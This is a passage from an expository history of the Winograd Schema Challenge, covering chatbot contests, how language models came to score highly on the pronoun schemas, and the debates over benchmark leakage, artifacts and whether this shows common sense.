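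His better objection was that the passages tested too many things at once. Many came from children's novels of the 1940s, with long interrupted sentences and words such as "cook-shanty". Some of his program's mistakes came from missing knowledge. For example, it could not work out why someone had mistaken tulip bulbs for onions, because it had no information about onions. But it also failed on the idiom "under his wing", because people do not have wings. In another passage it identified Edward correctly, then treated the "ward" in his name as a suffix, as in "backward", and shortened the name to "Ed", which was not one of the available answers. Dhondt therefore could not tell how much the scores reflected common sense rather than grammar. He suggested holding the schema round first.

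The organisers had wanted variety because a program that could cope with real prose would be useful. That variety would have made a pass more meaningful, but it made a failure harder to interpret, and every program failed in 2016. Dhondt's alternative would have given a clearer result, but it would have used up 60 schemas on programs that were mostly no better than chance.

### Schema questions in the Loebner Prize

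The organisers of the Loebner Prize had meanwhile started asking chatterbots similar questions. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *'Rose' Wins 2015 Loebner Contest, But Big Prize Remains Unclaimed* quoted two examples from that year's transcripts. When asked what was too big if a bed did not fit in a room, Rose, which went on to win, replied, "I don't even want to pretend that." When asked who needed the money if Alex lent some to Joe because "they" were broke, it replied, "huh?"

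In 2017 the selection round included two questions taken from the published schemas. Dhondt, who entered his program Arckon, describes the results in *turing test 2017 results* (2017). Six of the 16 programs correctly said that the suitcase was too small for the trophy, but this question had appeared in so many news articles about the challenge that many programmers had prepared for it. The other question involved a key, a lock and a keyhole full of chewing gum, and asked what the speaker "couldn't get out". Only four programs answered coherently, and all four said the lock. The people who took the test for comparison said the gum, the key or both, so the question was not very good. Arckon had identified "it" as the gum but left this out of its reply, a problem that a multiple-choice test would have avoided.

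The following year's questions asked what "they" refers to when a chicken roosts with a fox and "they" may be eaten, and what "it" refers to when someone goes to the toilet during a film because "it" was too long. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) gives the replies of all 11 programs. Only Momo, which finished eighth, answered both correctly. Tutor, which finished first, called the chicken question "only hypothetical" and answered neither question. Robert's program recognised the second question as a Winograd schema, said it would choose at random, and chose the toilet.

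These were only two of 20 questions, so a chatterbot could do badly on them and still reach the final. But they show how much the format matters, because Tutor's refusals would have counted as errors in the 2016 contest.

### No second contest

The organisers planned to hold the challenge again in February 2018, at a conference in New Orleans. Ortiz hoped for more entrants but did not expect anyone to pass. According to Boguslavsky and colleagues, the organisers cancelled it because too few people wanted to take part. Nuance withdrew its sponsorship and the $25,000 prize.

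In 2019 Commonsense Reasoning listed Microsoft Research, Facebook and the Allen Institute among the organisations still working on the problem. Researchers could test their programs on the published schemas at any time, without travelling to a conference or meeting the contest's conditions on disclosure.

Davis had written another 60 schemas for the contest in autumn 2015. Kocijan and colleagues reported in their 2023 review that he had kept them in reserve and never published them. In July 2026, the challenge's web page still listed only the 150 schemas in the public collection and did not mention any release of the others.

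## How did language models come to solve the schemas, and what does that show?

Less than four years after the 2016 contest, a language model with some extra training answered nine out of ten schema questions correctly. It had no hand-written facts about trophies or suitcases and no rules for reasoning about them.

### Which sentence is more probable?

A language model estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a whole sentence:

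P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In 2018 Trinh and Le used this to answer schema questions. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, which gives "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" and "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too big". The model's answer is the candidate whose sentence it assigns the higher probability. Comparing whole sentences can favor a candidate just because it is a more common word. A variant called partial scoring avoids this by comparing only the probabilities of the words after the candidate, here "is too big", and Trinh and Le found that it worked better.

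Pairing the sentences rules out clues that ignore the special word, but it doesn't rule out this method, because the model's estimate for "big" or "small" can depend on everything before it, including the noun that has just replaced the pronoun. Levesque and his co-authors had checked their schemas against much cruder statistics. Kocijan and colleagues now consider counts of search results, which ignore context, far too simple a measure.

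Fine-tuning improved the scores further. Researchers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it again on pronoun questions with the answers supplied. Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, did this in 2019 with BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. Later that year, Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on WinoGrande, a large new collection of questions. The table gives scores on WSC273, the first 273 sentences of the published schema collection, as Kocijan and colleagues list them.

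| Year | System | Fine-tuned on pronoun questions? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and web searches (Emami and colleagues) | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language models built for the task (Trinh and Le) | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT (Kocijan and colleagues) | Yes | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa (Sakaguchi and colleagues) | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

People had scored 92.1 per cent in Bender's test. Another group reported a human score of only 86.5 per cent on WSC273 but did not describe its method. RoBERTa therefore did about as well as people. Under the scoring rule from Levesque's lecture, with a penalty of five, RoBERTa's 27 errors would give it a score of 0.51, compared with about 0.6 for Bender's participants.

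Programs that reasoned with explicit knowledge fell behind language models, but reasoning was not their main obstacle. In 2019 Sharma wrote a reasoning program that solved 84.2 per cent of the schema sentences when people translated each sentence into the program's formal language and supplied the background facts. The program solved fewer than half when software did the translating.

The language models' own weakness was their sensitivity to the format of the question. A widely used set of language tests included schemas rewritten as textual entailment, so the model had to say whether "The demonstrators feared violence" followed from Winograd's sentence. In 2018 systems built on BERT did no better on these than a program that always gave the most common answer. Kocijan turned the questions back into choices between two nouns and scored 74.7 per cent. By June 2019 another team had reached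 89 per cent. The test questions in this set came from an unpublished collection, so the high score is hard to attribute to memorised answers.

### Clues, pairs and leaked answers

The first doubts concerned the questions. Trichelair and colleagues asked people to look for schema sentences that could be solved by word association alone, and those people identified 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. Word association links "repaired" to the roof because people often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees.

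These sentences broke Levesque's rules, but they explain little of the models' success. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained the RoBERTa system, which scored 89.7 per cent on the full set and 89.5 per cent without the 37.

Elazar and colleagues proposed three other explanations for the high scores: lax scoring, subtler clues left in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from training data.

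They objected that researchers scored the two halves of each schema separately. That method gives the same score, 50 per cent, to a program that guesses at random and to one that ignores the special word. If a program must get both halves right to score, random guessing earns 25 per cent, while the program that ignores the special word earns zero because it gives both halves the same answer.

RoBERTa got 244 of 272 halves right, but it got both halves right in only 108 of 136 pairs, or 79.4 per cent. Its 28 errors therefore fell in 28 different pairs, so in about one pair in five it chose the same noun whichever special word the sentence contained. People would also score lower on pairs than on halves. Someone who gets 92 per cent of the halves right and makes errors independently would get both halves right in about 0.92² ≈ 85 per cent of the pairs. Scored by pairs, RoBERTa is a few points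 behind people and well above chance.

To look for subtler clues, Elazar and colleagues removed parts of the sentences so that a person could not reliably choose the right answer. One version deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and another kept only the part containing the pronoun. The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It got 61 per cent of the halves right in the first version and 65 per cent in the second, so some clues remained. But it did about 25 points better with the complete sentence, a difference that clues of this sort cannot explain.

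Leakage is harder to assess. Levesque and colleagues called their questions Google-proof on the condition that nobody had posted the answers on the web. The schemas had been online since 2011, and the trophy sentence appeared in hundreds of articles. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) cite counts showing that two public collections of training text, RedPajama and The Pile, contain 58.2 per cent and about 30 per cent of the schema questions respectively. GPT-3's training text also included some of them, so its score is less impressive than it looks, although nobody can say by how much.

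Elazar and colleagues also objected to what models learn during fine-tuning. One WinoGrande training sentence compares a steel property with a wooden one, and the model must choose which was harder. A model that learns from this example that steel is hard can use that fact on Levesque's question about the ball and the table. In their view, a model should learn the format of a test from fine-tuning and get its common sense from somewhere else.

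Elazar and colleagues therefore tested models without any fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word, and asked, for example, whether "large" or "small" belonged in "because the trophy is too ___". On WinoGrande, the best model completed 21 per cent of the pairs, slightly below chance, and they concluded that all the models were performing at random. Their results on the original schemas don't fit that conclusion, because ALBERT, another relative of BERT, completed 58 per cent of those pairs, and 55 per cent without the 37 associative sentences. They gave these results less weight because of the leftover clues, but acknowledged that WinoGrande's sentences are less natural, which could have lowered the models' scores.

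### A larger and worse collection

Sakaguchi and colleagues had created WinoGrande because they too doubted that the programs passing Levesque's test had common sense. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 questions, giving each worker a random topic from the how-to website WikiHow to encourage variety. Other workers checked that the answers were clear.

A program then removed questions that seemed to contain a shortcut. It used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers and trained many very simple classifiers on random portions of the collection. A question became a candidate for removal if more than three quarters of the classifiers got it right, because a simple pattern in the numbers was evidently enough to answer it. The program repeated this until 12,282 questions remained.

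The filter often removed one half of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues counted 56 per cent of the remaining questions as having no twin, so more than half the collection lacked the feature that made a schema hard to cheat on. Some questions were also bad. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. In another, Justin was diagnosed as bipolar and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves.

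RoBERTa scored 79.1 per cent on WinoGrande, against 94 per cent for people. MIT Technology Review covered the work under the headline *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*. Removing the patterns that one model could exploit delayed the next models by little more than a year. By 2021, a larger model that had also trained on other common-sense tests had reached about 91 per cent.

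### Explanations, warnings and a verdict

Another test of whether models have the relevant knowledge is whether they can tell correct explanations of the schema answers from incorrect ones. For one collection of explanations, WinoLogic, researchers derived each answer in formal logic and then rewrote the steps in English. Kocijan and colleagues reported in January 2023 that models that answered the schemas correctly were often unable to pick the correct explanation.

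A poor explanation from a model would not prove much by itself, because people resolve most pronouns without noticing any ambiguity, and many would struggle to say how they did it. Failing to recognise a good explanation among bad ones is stronger evidence, since most people can recognise one even when they could not have produced it themselves.

Ortiz, who had suggested asking for explanations in 2013, was not the only one with early worries about the test. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no progress on understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, who works on language processing, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. At the 2012 conference where Morgenstern presented the test, Craig Boutilier asked whether she and her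 co-authors would really be convinced that a system was intelligent if it passed. In 2015 Dan Weld predicted that researchers would find ways to game any narrow test.

Kocijan and colleagues write that all of them turned out to be right. Hovy was certainly right, since Kocijan was a graduate student when he scored 72.5 per cent. Hofstadter was only partly right. He expected engineers to put enormous effort into one narrow kind of sentence, and some did, but GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent without any fine-tuning on schemas. The most effective technique was a general one that also improved translation, summaries and much else.

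*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, in which Kocijan and colleagues set out this history, carries particular weight because Davis and Morgenstern, two of the test's creators, are among its authors. They conclude that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning. They draw four lessons for anyone designing a test:

- Be cautious with proxies. Nobody had given a solid argument that a program able to resolve these pronouns would have common sense in general.
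- Do not assume that a machine must do a task the way people do it.
- Cover the whole subject. Only one published schema involves reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs, and there is hardly anything on crafts or farming.
- Expect a trade-off between a test that is easy to mark and one that settles the question. Had they required explanations, they would probably now be writing about how hard those were to mark.

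For future tests, they suggest asking for free-form answers about long documents, or questioning a system interactively to see how deep its understanding goes. The second suggestion closely resembles the test Levesque had wanted to replace, a conversation with a persistent interrogator.

Their evidence that machines still lacked common sense came from systems of 2022 and earlier. They mention nonsensical answers from language models, including GPT-3's failure on an example from 1972, and robots with very little grasp of their surroundings. This was a reasonable description in January 2023, but it is not evidence about later models.

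### Did the models learn common sense from text?

The same results support a more favourable reading, in which the models passed because they had picked up much of the relevant knowledge from what people write. The 2012 paper allowed for this when it accepted that statistical methods might work better. The second of the four lessons, that a machine need not do a task as people do it, also supports this reading, since a machine that doesn't use explicit facts and logical steps may still have the knowledge.

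Some of Elazar and colleagues' own data suggest this. ALBERT's score rose suddenly after only 500 training examples and slowly after that. Five hundred sentences cannot contain much common sense. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may already have had some of the knowledge and may have learned from the examples how to reason with it.

This would be an awkward result for Levesque. In his 2013 lecture he doubted that anyone could put a small program on the web and leave it to learn what it needed by itself. Training a language model is fairly close to that, because the learning procedure is short compared with what it produces and nobody enters the facts by hand. The resulting model is large, though. Kocijan and colleagues mention models with a hundred billion adjustable numbers, trained on half a trillion words.

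Kocijan and colleagues reply that real knowledge of containers should be useful for more than resolving pronouns. The same facts explain why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase, why milk won't fit in a bottle, and how a robot should pack a box. A fine-tuned model might be able to use them only for the task it was fine-tuned on. This is a good objection to RoBERTa's score and a weaker one to GPT-3's. Researchers can test it by checking whether a model that resolves the pronoun can also plan how to pack the box.

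Browning and LeCun (2023), in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, reject an assumption that both sides share. They argue that resolving pronouns looked like a test of common sense only to people who accepted an older view, associated with symbolic AI, of how understanding language relates to knowledge. On their view, the schemas test linguistic competence, and no other test in language is likely to reveal much about common sense either. Bennett, in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1*, comes close to the opposite view. His analysis of the councilmen sentence suggests that resolving its pronoun takes detailed common-sense knowledge, a rich inventory of the kinds of things in the world, and special methods of inference.

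Bennett shows how much a program would need to work the sentence out in logic, but doesn't show that every program needs that much. However, Levesque's XYZZY example is a problem for Browning and LeCun, because even a fluent speaker who doesn't know that the material is mostly air can only guess the answer. They could count that fact as part of knowing what "styrofoam" means, but then linguistic competence would include much of what Levesque called common sense.

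Levesque, who was not an author of the 2023 review, argued in his 2017 book, *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, that systems trained on large amounts of data would be unreliable in situations too rare to appear in the data, and that people use common sense to deal with such situations. In *Machines like Us* (2022), he and Ronald Brachman argued for building common sense into machines through explicit knowledge and reasoning. Both books came out before ChatGPT.

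### Altered schemas and cleaner ones

If a model has the knowledge to answer a question, rewording the question should make little difference. Gevers and colleagues tested this by rewriting WinoGrande sentences, and 100 of the original schemas, so that the missing noun came at the end. The accuracy of Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, fell from 78 to 70 per cent on the main WinoGrande set and from 88 to 66 per cent on the schemas.

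Memorisation probably explains part of the larger fall, since the schemas appear widely on the web in their original wording. It doesn't explain the fall on WinoGrande, because the Pythia models had seen none of those questions in training and still did worse on the reworded versions.

However, the rewording also changed how Gevers and colleagues scored the answers. They used partial scoring for the original sentences. The reworded sentences put the candidate at the end, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves, which again favors more common words. They consider the new measure better and suggest that the change may account for some of the drop. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of wording, and it covered only open models released by 2024.

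Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested stronger models on schema questions. They took 200 questions, removed five that were badly written, and checked every remaining error by hand. They instructed most of the models to reason step by step before answering; the others, such as o1, do so by default.

| Model | Errors in 195 questions | Correct |
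|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3 | 98.5% |
| o1 (high setting) | 5 | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 12 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 88.7% |
| Mistral Small | 39 | 80.0% |

The best of these models did better than people had done on the uncleaned collection, although nobody tested people on the same 195 questions. The questions had been public for over a decade, so leakage into the training data may have helped, but evidently not enough to produce perfect scores. The models' scores also follow their general ability fairly closely. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

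Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, got one question wrong. In it, the speaker can't find a spoon and stirs some coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". The models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. People often write about pens and ink together but hardly ever about ink in coffee, so this is the kind of rare situation in which Levesque expected trained systems to fail. However, the best of the models that missed this question got nearly everything else right.
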